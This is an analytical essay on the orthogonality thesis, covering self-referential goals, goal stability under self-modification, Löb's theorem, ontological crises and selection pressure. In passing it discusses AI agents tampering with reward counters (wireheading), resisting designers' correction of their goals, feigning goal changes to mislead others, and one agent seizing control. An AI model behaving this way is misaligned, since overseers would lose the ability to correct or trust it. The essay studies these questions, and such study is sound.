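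An objection from an online forum also begins with a thermostat. Taken naively, the thesis implies that a paperclip maximiser can be exactly as intelligent as a thermostat. But a thermostat responds only to temperature and can't represent a paperclip. According to the objection, an AI can steer only towards things that appear in its sensory input or its model of the world. If its model contains only the objects in a room, it can put all the red squares in a line, but it can't do what a person in the room intends, because the model doesn't include people or intentions.

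One reply was that if we judge intelligence by behaviour, an engineer could give a system a more detailed model of the world without making it more intelligent, as long as its plans got no better. This is true, but a machine that knew all about paperclips and planned no better than a thermostat would hardly be pursuing paperclips. Another commenter gave a better answer, which was to use Armstrong's restricted thesis instead. It covers only highly intelligent agents, so the thermostat is not a counterexample.

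The forum post also raised a practical concern. If an AI's abilities would suddenly leap past ours once it understood the world well enough, developers might want to settle its goal before then, but some goals might be too complex for any AI below that level of understanding. Commenters replied that human goals can't require more than human intelligence, since humans have them, and that a well-trained dog wants to do what its owner wants even when it doesn't fully understand what that is.

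The integration constraint is probably a matter of degree. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) adapts an argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to an ordinary paperclip-making machine. Nobody thinks the machine really wants to make paperclips, because it stops when the wire jams or the power fails. If it looked for more wire, protected its power supply, tested new designs and persuaded people to bring it materials, we would eventually have to say that it really wanted to make paperclips.

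Petersen also argues that greater intelligence makes an agent's goals more definite. A frog will snap at a small metal ball that flies past, so it is unclear whether the frog is after flies or just small, dark, moving things. If the frog also checked for warmth and smell, and left for a better pond when it kept catching metal balls, "flies" would be the better answer. On this view, a very simple agent can't have a precise goal even with unlimited storage, because nothing about the agent would distinguish the precise goal from a vaguer one.

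*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes a way to measure this, proposed by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For each utility function the agent might have, the method takes the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by that function as the agent does, and subtracts the length of the function's description. The best candidate is the function with the largest difference, because it explains a lot of complicated behaviour with a short goal. A "goal" that lists everything the agent does is about as long as the behaviour itself, so its difference is close to zero.

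### Goals that take too long to check

A goal can be short and still take a very long time to check. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, studied preferences written as rules such as "with red wine, I prefer meat to fish, all else being equal". Each rule allows an outcome to be improved by changing one feature. One outcome beats another if a chain of these improvements leads from the worse outcome to the better one.

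The rules save space, since a full ranking of the outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features. But a chain of improvements can also be exponentially long. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that deciding whether one outcome beats another is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

Finding out whether the rules lead in a circle is just as hard. Suppose someone wants their umbrella to match their coat but their coat to differ from their umbrella. They start with both black, then change the coat to white, the umbrella to white, the coat back to black and finally the umbrella back to black. With four rules the circle is obvious, but with thousands it might be so long that the agent never notices it.

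These results are about worst cases, and an agent can often manage with an estimate. Chess programs play superbly without working out whether each position is a win. An agent that needed twenty years to check its goal exactly could use a quick approximation in the meantime, though it would be acting on the approximation nearly all the time.

Some measures of complexity account for both storage and speed by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. At a billion steps a second, Armstrong's twenty years is about 6 × 10^17 steps, which adds only 59 bits. A goal could therefore be simple by such a measure and still cripple the agent, so it is better to treat the limits on storage and speed separately.

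### Goals that are too hard to pursue

In Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal on Arbital, the scrambled number that should come out as zero is a hash of the quantum state of the universe. The hash comes from a standard program called SHA512, which turns any data into a string of 512 bits. Lloyd's figure of 10^90 bits is also a minimum for simulating the universe on a quantum computer, so no agent inside the universe could expect to hold all the data, let alone work out how to change the hash.

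If the goal concerns a text file instead of the universe, the only difficulty left is finding a solution. "Write a file whose hash is all zeros" fits on one line, and a laptop can check a file in a fraction of a second. But designers of hash functions try to make trial and error the only way to find such a file, and each attempt has about a 1 in 10^154 chance of success. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. An intelligent agent could have this goal and search ingeniously, but it would almost certainly fail.

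Yudkowsky's contradictory goal, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, fails for another reason. If we write it as a utility function, every outcome gets the same score, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. An agent that hadn't yet noticed the contradiction might still spend a long time trying to achieve the goal.

| Goal | Storing it | Checking an outcome | Finding good actions |
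|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Match a patternless list of good patterns for 400 lamps | Impossible | Easy for anyone who had the list | Easy for anyone who had the list |
| Satisfy thousands of interlocking preference rules | Easy | Sometimes infeasible | Small improvements are easy |
| Write a file whose hash is all zeros | Easy | Easy | Infeasible |
| Make the number of apples both even and odd | Easy | Easy, since every count fails | Impossible |

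### The goal in the envelope

An agent with little memory might store directions to a goal instead of the goal itself. Petersen discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI's final goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a letter in a certain envelope. The letter could be a million bits long, but the AI would only have to remember which envelope to open. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists more ambitious versions. An AI could aim for whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values, or for what a simulated person would say they valued after thinking about it with enormous computing power.

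An agent like this can act before it knows what is in the letter. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the letter specifies paperclips and a 30 per cent chance that it specifies staples. The agent has enough wire for 10 paperclips or 20 staples, and each item of the kind specified is worth 1 point. Making paperclips has an expected score of 10 × 0.7 = 7, and making staples has an expected score of 20 × 0.3 = 6. Opening the envelope first raises the expected score to 7 + 6 = 13, because the agent will then make the right item in either case. The agent therefore wants to read the letter, even though reading it is not part of its final goal.

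The counting argument still applies to indirect goals, because in any one world 2^100 sets of directions can lead to at most 2^100 goals. But indirect goals let people choose which goals those are. If a set of directions tells the agent to follow the instructions in an envelope, anyone can give it a long goal by writing the goal down and putting it in the envelope.

The agent still has to find the letter, read it in pieces if it is too long to remember, and work out what the writer meant. A thermostat can't do any of this, so the weakest agents gain nothing from the envelope. The work can be too much for powerful agents as well. Bostrom also considered an agent that weighs many possible utility functions by how likely each is to be the right one, and Petersen quotes him calling this "wildly computationally intractable". Christiano noted on Arbital that the directions themselves might be longer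 than the simplest goals, which could make the agent slightly less efficient.

The directions must also be precise. If the goal is to satisfy whatever letter the envelope contains, the agent could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. *Superintelligence 21* explains how an agent might avoid a similar temptation. Suppose it treats its owner's use of the word "friendly" as a clue to something else that it cares about. Tricking the owner into saying the word would then gain it nothing, because the trick would make the clue less reliable. A commenter there doubted that training could produce such an agent, since a machine that learns from labels might learn to control the labels instead.

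*A testable approach to AI value alignment* argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't address goals that describe properties for the agent to discover, whereas a paperclip maximizer has a complete goal from the start. But the envelope agent also has a complete final goal, to do what the letter asks, and has to discover how to achieve it. Bostrom says this kind of learning changes only the AI's beliefs about its goal. Petersen is willing to call it learning a final value, since the agent makes a vague goal more specific.

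If the goal written in the letter were human welfare and the letter later turned out to be a forgery, the envelope agent would stop promoting welfare and look for the real letter, while an agent that wanted welfare for its own sake would keep promoting it.

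## What of goals that refer to the agent itself?

Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false when "taken literally", mainly because of goals that refer to the agent pursuing them. An agent might want to be much less efficient, to impress people who want it to be less efficient, or to prove a theorem that even a cleverer version of itself couldn't prove. His restricted thesis therefore excludes every goal that refers intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. But these goals are counterexamples for different reasons, and some of the goals he excludes aren't counterexamples at all.

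### The wish to be stupid

In Armstrong's earlier draft, the agent's wish was "I want to be an idiot!" He accepts that such an agent might start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Bostrom makes a similar point about a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, and calls this a dynamical constraint, meaning a limit on how an agent can change over time.

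Strictly speaking, a superintelligence that wants to be stupid is not a counterexample to Armstrong's thesis. He says he is concerned with which agents can exist, and this one could, even if only briefly. It need not have wanted to be stupid while it was becoming intelligent, because someone could copy a brilliant machine and change the copy's goal.

Bostrom mentions this constraint only for minds that can modify themselves. A machine that wanted to be stupid but couldn't reach its own code would stay intelligent, possibly for years, and would presumably use its intelligence to look for a way to gain access.

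An agent that wants to be stupid, and can make itself so, may still have a reason to wait. Suppose it scores one point for every year it spends as an idiot. If it makes itself stupid today, it can expect to last 10 years before a fatal accident. If it first spends 20 years building a safe home and machines to look after it, it can expect to last 1,000 years after that. A good planner would therefore stay intelligent for another 20 years.

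The goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient is even easier to combine with intelligence. The agent can pretend to be stupid, which it needs intelligence to keep doing, but it may really have to become stupid if these people can look inside it.

However, the same thing could happen to an agent whose goal has nothing to do with intelligence. Someone could offer a paperclip maximizer a billion paperclips to make itself stupid. Miller and colleagues similarly mention agents that others treat worse because they know the agents are rational. This is a good reason for Armstrong to exclude only goals that refer to intelligence "intrinsically", since a strange enough bribe could otherwise get any goal excluded.

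### Gödel sentences

Armstrong's mathematical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write such a sentence for any set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. The sentence is about numbers, but it amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms did prove it, they would also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove their own Gödel sentence, so the sentence is true.

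A stronger set of axioms can prove it, such as the original axioms plus the assumption that they are consistent. But the stronger set has a new Gödel sentence, which it can't prove.

Suppose each level of intelligence has its own consistent axioms, which prove everything the level below can prove, plus the lower level's Gödel sentence. An agent at level 5 wants to prove the Gödel sentence of level 6. It can't, because that sentence can't be proved even from the axioms of level 6. If the agent raises itself to level 6, the more intelligent being it could become is now at level 7, so it needs to prove a different sentence, which it can't prove either. This may be what Armstrong means when he calls such a motivation mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. If the agent's goal had stayed fixed on the level-6 sentence, it could have raised itself to level 7 and proved it.

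This picture is too simple, because real minds don't have a fixed list of axioms, and a mind could become a better planner without accepting new ones. But even in this picture, an agent could still have the Gödel goal. Armstrong allows logically impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens, so this goal is no exception to his thesis. It would be an exception to Yudkowsky's weak form, which is about agents that pursue their goals well, but that form already excludes intractable goals, so neither thesis needs a special rule about self-reference.

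### Wanting something for the right reason

Some goals concern how an agent thinks rather than what results it produces. Yudkowsky's example is to make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips, and it is hard to see how any agent could satisfy this goal. An agent that values paperclips makes them for the reason the goal rules out, while one that makes them for wages has only an instrumental reason. An agent that loved bent wire for its own sake might qualify, but then its final goal would be bent wire. People sometimes have a similar problem, such as wanting to be the kind of person who helps others without thinking about what kind of person they are.

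For a simpler example, suppose a robot scores one point if, at noon, its final goal is anything other than scoring that point.

| Robot's final goal at noon | Score |
|---|---:|
| Scoring the point | 0 |
| Making paperclips | 1 |
| Making staples | 1 |

The goal isn't contradictory, since most robots would satisfy it without trying. A robot that has the goal at eleven o'clock can still satisfy it by rewriting itself before noon to want staples. But if the rule is that scoring the point must never be its final goal, the robot fails as soon as it has that goal. Every plan scores zero, so the goal gives the robot no reason to choose one plan over another, however intelligent it is.

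Wire bends the same way whether an agent wants paperclips or staples, but giving the robot its goal changes the facts that the goal is about.

Not every goal about goals defeats itself like this. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion, which it could achieve by changing itself. A commenter on Armstrong's draft expected agents that cared about some property of their own goals to rewrite those goals until they had the property. The commenter didn't expect all such agents to end up with the same goals, because they could care about different properties.

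### Does every goal about the world refer to the agent?

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on an online forum, argues that Armstrong's exception is much broader than he suggests. According to the post, the exception covers any goal that refers to any part of the machinery that makes the agent intelligent. A chess program isn't an exception because it isn't on the board. But an AI that tries to change the physical world is part of that world, and a powerful one is too important a part to leave out of its own model. The post concludes that every powerful AI with a goal about the world is an exception to the thesis.

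This confuses the AI's model with its goal. A paperclip maximizer has to model itself, because its decisions will affect how many paperclips there are, but its goal is still only about paperclips. The self-reference in the model is not paradoxical either, since programs called quines can print their own complete source code.

The post also has an argument about engineering. It divides an AI into a model that predicts the world, a value function that scores possible worlds, and a search that looks for actions with high scores. Updating the model makes it fit the world, while the search tries to make the world fit the value function. The post expects these two processes to interfere with each other:

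- If the search is much cleverer than the model, it will tamper with the model so that everything appears to be going well. AI researchers call this kind of self-deception wireheading.
- If the model is much cleverer than the search, it will feed the search misleading predictions so that the search acts in ways that make the model's mistakes come true.

The post's solution to the tampering is to add "don't break the world model" to the value function. It considers this a general contradiction of the thesis, because a powerful AI could then no longer have just any goal. But the restriction would be very mild, since we could add the same clause to "make paperclips" or to "promote human welfare", and the thesis would still give us no reason to expect one goal more than the other.

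The clause may not even be necessary. One commenter pointed out that an agent that wants to do something difficult will want an accurate model as an instrumental goal, though it needs a reasonable model to begin with in order to realise this. Another considered an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible according to its own counting machinery. A weak version might make paperclips, and a stronger one might trick the counter, but both would be pursuing the same goal. Suppose the AI's present, undamaged model makes these predictions:

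| Plan | Real paperclips | Number on the counter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build a factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tamper with the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An AI that wants real paperclips will build the factory, because its present model predicts that tampering with the counter would produce none, whereas an AI that wants a high number on the counter will tamper with it. Designers may find it hard to build the first kind, as the commenter acknowledged, but that is a problem for the trainability claim.

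Other commenters objected that the post treats the model as a second agent with its own wishes. To trick the search, the model would need an accurate picture of the world and a planner to choose the most useful lies. If all the paperclips were on the left and the model "wanted" to go right, it might have to invent a horde of zombies on the left while keeping track that there were none. The model would then be a complete AI with its own model and search inside it. One commenter added that nobody had identified separate parts for modelling and goal-seeking in the AI models then in the news. If the two are mixed together, it may make no sense to ask which is smarter.

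The poster replied with a weaker version of the argument, that an agent inside the world has to aim for a correct model and an improved world at once. This is a real difficulty, and the theorems about AIXI don't remove it, because AIXI is what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls a dualistic agent, meaning it is outside its environment. But an agent faces this difficulty whether it wants paperclips or human welfare, so it doesn't show that intelligence favours either goal.

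### Is the exclusion ad hoc?

A commenter on Armstrong's draft wrote that a committed opponent of the thesis would say most goals are inconsistent in the same way as the wish to be stupid, but less obviously. A defender could add an exception for each new example, but the thesis would then amount only to the claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal it can be combined with.

Armstrong's exclusion avoids this because it depends on what a goal is about. We can usually tell whether a goal refers to the agent's intelligence before we know whether an intelligent agent could have it. There is also good reason to treat such goals separately, because changing one also changes something it is about. The exclusion is therefore principled, but much wider than it needs to be.

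A highly intelligent agent could have the goal of becoming more intelligent, even though this goal refers to the agent's intelligence as directly as the wish to be stupid does. A commenter on *a caveat to the orthogonality thesis*, the forum post about the thermostat, argued that this goal should be especially common among intelligent agents, because it leads agents to keep improving themselves. The commenter then noticed that Armstrong's exclusion made the point moot.

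Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's draft wanted designers to build AIs that value rationality for its own sake. They found it odd that people who believe in orthogonality overlook this goal, since the thesis implies that such AIs are possible. Bostrom's wording does imply this, though his "more or less" allows for exceptions. Armstrong's restricted thesis leaves this goal out, so it doesn't settle whether such AIs are possible.

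The exclusion also covers some ordinary goals. It covers growing wiser if wisdom includes intelligence. It covers staying oneself if that means keeping one's present mental abilities, but not if it means keeping one's memories and friends. A superintelligence could want to keep its present abilities and remain superintelligent, but a human-level AI with the same goal would refuse every upgrade.

Honesty doesn't refer to how intelligent an agent is, so Armstrong's thesis covers it. It is a harder case for Yudkowsky's distinction between results and ways of thinking, because being honest partly means saying what one believes. An agent that wanted only to avoid saying what it believed to be false could convince itself of convenient falsehoods and then repeat them sincerely. If it instead wanted to avoid saying anything that was in fact false, deceiving itself wouldn't help, and it would have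 a reason to check its facts.

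## Can an agent keep its goal as it becomes more capable?

Armstrong defends only a static claim, that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. The dynamic claim is that an agent can start with almost any goal and keep it while becoming much more intelligent. The dynamic claim matters for any AI that reaches superintelligence by improving itself or designing its successors.

### Gandhi and the pill

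Yudkowsky's argument for the dynamic claim, on Arbital, begins with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, and he refuses it because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he thinks would be bad. He would be happy with his new desires after taking the pill, but he has no reason to care about that when he decides.

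A paperclip maximizer would refuse a similar change because, as Häggström argued, it would judge the new goal by how many paperclips would result. An agent that could rewrite itself but chooses to keep its final goal is called reflectively stable. The argument applies equally to paperclips, staples and kindness, so it gives no reason to expect intelligent agents to end up with one goal rather than another.

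Bostrom calls the resulting instrumental goal "goal-content integrity". For software, he considers it more fundamental than survival, because when one copy of a program stops running, its goal can still be pursued as long as something else with the same goal carries on.

This kind of argument doesn't make every belief permanent too. Someone who thinks the sky is green expects that a future self who thought it was blue would be wrong, but also knows that looking up would provide evidence, and so has a reason to look and to believe the result. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it goes on wanting paperclips, because that wouldn't lead to more paperclips.

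A better objection, from a commenter on Arbital, is that the argument shows that agents will try to preserve their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might protect them carefully and keep losing money because of them.

### Three ways to value the future

Gandhi knows what the pill does and judges it by his present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when an agent fails to do one or both. In the paper's model, an agent acts on the world at each step and can also replace its own policy or utility function. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

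Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves, and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the program lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes.
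- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The AI averages 0.6 per step when it plays properly. With the new utility function it would stop caring about its moves and average only 0.1 by the old standard. Counting from the next step, the three agents would make these estimates:

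| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent might wreck its own circuits by accident, because it doesn't expect this to affect what it does.

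Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. It could still rewrite its code to run faster, for example. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had offered a proof that a self-modifying agent would not change its utility function, but in that proof the agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem holds however the agent chooses between options with equal expected utility.

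Everitt and colleagues admit that their theorem that realistic agents perform well is nearly tautological, since they define these agents as maximising the original utility. The theorem is useful mainly because it states what reflective stability requires. Real systems may not meet these requirements, and Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, can give it a reason to change its goal.

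Even a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes only the input to the agent's utility function. The agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its goal. If they had built it to revise its utility function as it learned, it might modify itself to stop learning.

The proof also assumes that the agent's observations depend on its outward actions and not on its changes to itself, so nobody in the model can notice that its goal has changed and treat the agent differently.

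### Löb's theorem

An agent that designs a cleverer successor usually can't predict what the successor will do, because if it could work out all of its successor's decisions in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), therefore looked for agents that could trust their successors on the basis of general facts about how those successors make decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the term "tiling" for an agent that builds others like itself, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor.

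They found an obstacle for agents that rely on logical proof. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action will serve its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms:

1. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude that those actions really will serve the goal.
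3. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true", and it has to prove this principle from T.
4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P.
5. The agent can therefore trust the successor only about statements that the agent can already prove, which defeats the purpose of building it.

The theorem is surprising because it seems harmless for T to prove that whatever it proves is true. Suppose T does prove "if T proves P, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it also proves that T proves L, and therefore proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Combining this with "if T proves P, then P" gives "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. T has now proved L, so it proves P. If T proved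 "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P, it would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

The agent could instead build a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong set of axioms can sometimes prove a weaker set sound. But that successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms. If the first agent's axioms were at level 100 and each generation's were one level weaker, no weaker set would be left after 100 generations.

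This difficulty doesn't depend on what the agent wants. An agent that wanted to promote human welfare would have as much trouble vouching for its successor as a paperclip maximizer would. The difficulty arises from demanding proof, which people don't do when they trust a colleague. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

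Demski and colleagues sketch theorems about updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on its outward behaviour. The result is not very satisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust its later self to work anything out.

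Another version chooses one action at a time and can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80 per cent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may therefore press red twice and earn $5 instead of $10, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

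Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise. In their most realistic theorem, each modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

Arbital describes other tiling agents whose computing time, as of early 2017, was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. A statement of size 10, for example, might take 2^(2^10) steps, or about 10^308. All these designs allow any utility function. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks only benevolent agents can be stable must explain why researchers could make the designs efficient for benevolence but not for paperclips.

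Christiano suggests that only goals about sensory data might be stable, based on the speculation that a powerful system can reliably retrain its own parts only on things it can measure directly. Even so, this wouldn't favour benevolence either.

### When "paperclip" stops meaning anything

Gandhi can refuse the pill because he can imagine its effects and knows which of them he would hate. An agent may lose this ability when it learns that the world doesn't contain the things its goal is about. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. If its goal refers to things in that ontology and it adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. This is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Miller and colleagues give the example of an AGI that wants as many souls as possible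 to go to heaven and then works out that there is no heaven.

Paperclips exist, but the word could still become unclear. Suppose an AI's first model of the world contains wire and paper, and its goal is to make paperclips. Its later model contains only atoms, so it has to decide which arrangements of atoms count. A one-gram steel paperclip has about 10^22 of them, and the old model never specified how many it could lose. A commenter on Arbital wondered whether a paperclip maximizer might take liberties with the word once it learned that static electricity can hold paper together. It might have to choose between these plans:

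| Plan | Bent wires that hold paper | Things of any kind that hold paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build a wire factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Put static charges on paper | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If everything that held paper in the AI's old model was a bent wire, its goal may never have distinguished between the two columns. The argument about Gandhi doesn't help, because it relies on the AI judging a change by its present goal, and that goal doesn't determine which column to use.

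Some goals already specify how the agent should respond to new knowledge. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Proving the conjecture would change what the agent does but not its final goal. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer's goal could define a paperclip as whatever its designers would have called one. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving ontological crises, in which an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it has since replaced.

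An agent without such a procedure might become much more intelligent and be unable to keep its goal in any clear sense. But this gives little support to the idea that goals converge, because an undefined goal could be redefined in many ways. Some goals would probably survive changes of ontology better than others. A goal about the number on a certain sensor might survive many changes, while a goal about human welfare could be more fragile than one about paperclips, since nobody has defined human welfare precisely in any ontology.

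### When an agent would choose a new goal

An agent with a perfectly clear goal might still want to replace it. Bostrom gives four possible reasons:

- Other agents can see its goals, and will make better deals with it if they like what they see.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
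- Part of its goal costs more to store than it is worth.

In all these cases, the agent best serves its present goal by adopting a different one. Gandhi might take the pill if someone would otherwise kill a million people and he expected to kill fewer after taking it. The same reasoning that supports reflective stability here leads the agent to change its goal.

Miller and colleagues focus on changes an AGI makes to its utility function to influence other agents. Such a change makes sense only if the AGI cares how others treat it, they can see at least part of its utility function, and it expects the change to advance its original goal. An AGI that dominates its environment has no such reason to change its goal, since it doesn't depend on how others treat it.

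Where a few other agents matter, the AGI might change its goal to make a promise believable. In Miller and colleagues' example, it promises to reward Alice if she plays Nice rather than Mean. They rank the outcomes without giving numbers, but suppose the payoffs are these:

| Alice plays | AGI gives the reward | Paperclips for the AGI | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nice | Yes | 70 | 15 |
| Nice | No | 100 | −10 |
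| Mean | No | 20 | 0 |

Once Alice has played Nice, the AGI gets 100 paperclips by breaking its promise and 70 by keeping it. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, which leaves the AGI with 20. Now suppose the AGI adds a rule to its utility function that subtracts 50 points for a broken promise. Breaking the promise now scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than the 70 for keeping it, so the AGI will keep it. Alice foresees this too and plays Nice, and the AGI gets 70 paperclips instead of 20.

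Alice doesn't have to be certain that the change is real. If she thinks it is real with probability q, playing Nice is worth 15q − 10(1 − q), or 25q − 10, which is positive if q is above 0.4. But the AGI would do better by only pretending to change, since it could then collect 100 paperclips. So Alice has good reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the AGI has a reason to make its code easier to read.

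The AGI could also solve this problem without changing its goal. If it followed updateless decision theory, it would do what it would have wanted to commit to before Alice moved, which is to pay her. If Alice could tell that the AGI reasoned this way, it would get the same 70 paperclips. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that questions about decision theory probably matter here but leave them aside.

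A strategic change need not make an agent nicer. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AGI has a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it is strong (a loss of 0 for the AGI), destroy it if it is weak (a loss of 100), and raid the surrounding fields if unsure (a loss of 10). An AGI that can't lie loses 50 on average, because its silence reveals when the castle is weak. An AGI that everybody knows can lie always loses 10, because the attacker is always unsure.

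A series of goal changes, each sensible when the agent makes it, can also lead to an outcome that is disastrous by the agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that ally by agreeing to give equal weight to both products. They then meet a stronger AGI that values thumbtacks, assigns negative value to paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each product, while adopting the stronger AGI's goal would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared goal, war scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 and adopting the new goal scores 0.5 × 300 = 150. Both therefore adopt it, and the former paperclip maximizer now assigns negative value to paperclips.

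The agent could have prevented this by allowing later changes only if they were also improvements by the standard of its original goal. But its ally might then have trusted it less. Reflective stability at each step therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will end up with a goal it would have accepted at the start.

In the most competitive environment, where falling slightly behind is fatal, Miller and colleagues also assume that the AGIs have the same technology and don't coordinate. Each AGI gives a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents and the rest to its original goal. If an AGI that is 51 per cent devoted to its allies attracts more of them than one that is 50 per cent, each AGI has a reason to raise p slightly, and p approaches 1.

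The AGIs might then have nearly the same goal, but a mixture of aggressive and passive agents could also last, because aggressive agents do well among passive ones and badly among their own kind. The assumption that the AGIs don't coordinate is also doubtful. They can influence one another only because they can see one another's utility functions, and seeing them would also help the AGIs enforce a limit on p. Miller and colleagues recognise this, but point out that an AGI might cheat in a way that only one neighbour could see.

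### Intelligence as the final goal

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that intelligent agents tend towards one goal, intelligence itself. On his view, self-preservation and the pursuit of resources begin as means, but competition turns them into ends. Evolution gave animals hunger because eating helped them to reproduce, and they came to want food for its own sake. Land expects the same to happen to intelligence, because it improves every other means. He also argues that a mind has to want to think to become intelligent, so one that cared more about something else would sometimes choose to stop thinking.

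An agent can want to think only because thinking serves its final goal. A paperclip maximizer might spend billions of years improving itself and start making paperclips only when further thought would no longer increase the total number it could make.

An older online post, Berglas's *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, gives a simple version of the argument from competition. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. Suppose one of several superintelligent paperclip makers loses its goal through a programming error and merely continues to exist. Because it no longer spends resources on paperclips, it gradually displaces the others.

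Suppose the AI without the goal grows by 10 per cent per period, while a paperclip maker uses a little of its resources to make paperclips and grows by 9.9 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first will be about 8,900 times larger after 10,000 periods. But a patient paperclip maker could delay making paperclips and grow by 10 per cent too. Even an impatient one with a head start of 100 periods would be about 12,600 times its original size when its rival appeared. The rival would need about 10,400 periods to catch up, and the paperclip maker would have strong reason to destroy it before then.

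Commenters replying to Berglas also disagreed about whether AIs would let their goals drift. One thought drift would help an AI survive, because it could make varied copies of itself and the fittest would spread. Another answered that an AI that didn't guard against drift would keep changing until it happened to acquire a goal that made it resist drift. If that is right, drift eventually produces stable goals, but these could be almost any goals that give an agent a reason to protect itself.

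*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the April 2026 essay, develops Land's view more carefully. It predicts only that competition will favour intelligent machines that value intelligence and keeping their options open, and doesn't claim they will be kind. The essay cites the way human drives have broadened, for example from exploring the next valley to mapping the oldest light in the universe. This is weak evidence for Land's conclusion, because people have also kept their taste for food and sex, as the essay acknowledges, and few want intelligence above all else.

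The essay lists five results that would count against its view or make it less comforting:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
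- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- One agent takes control and locks in a simple goal before competition can change it.

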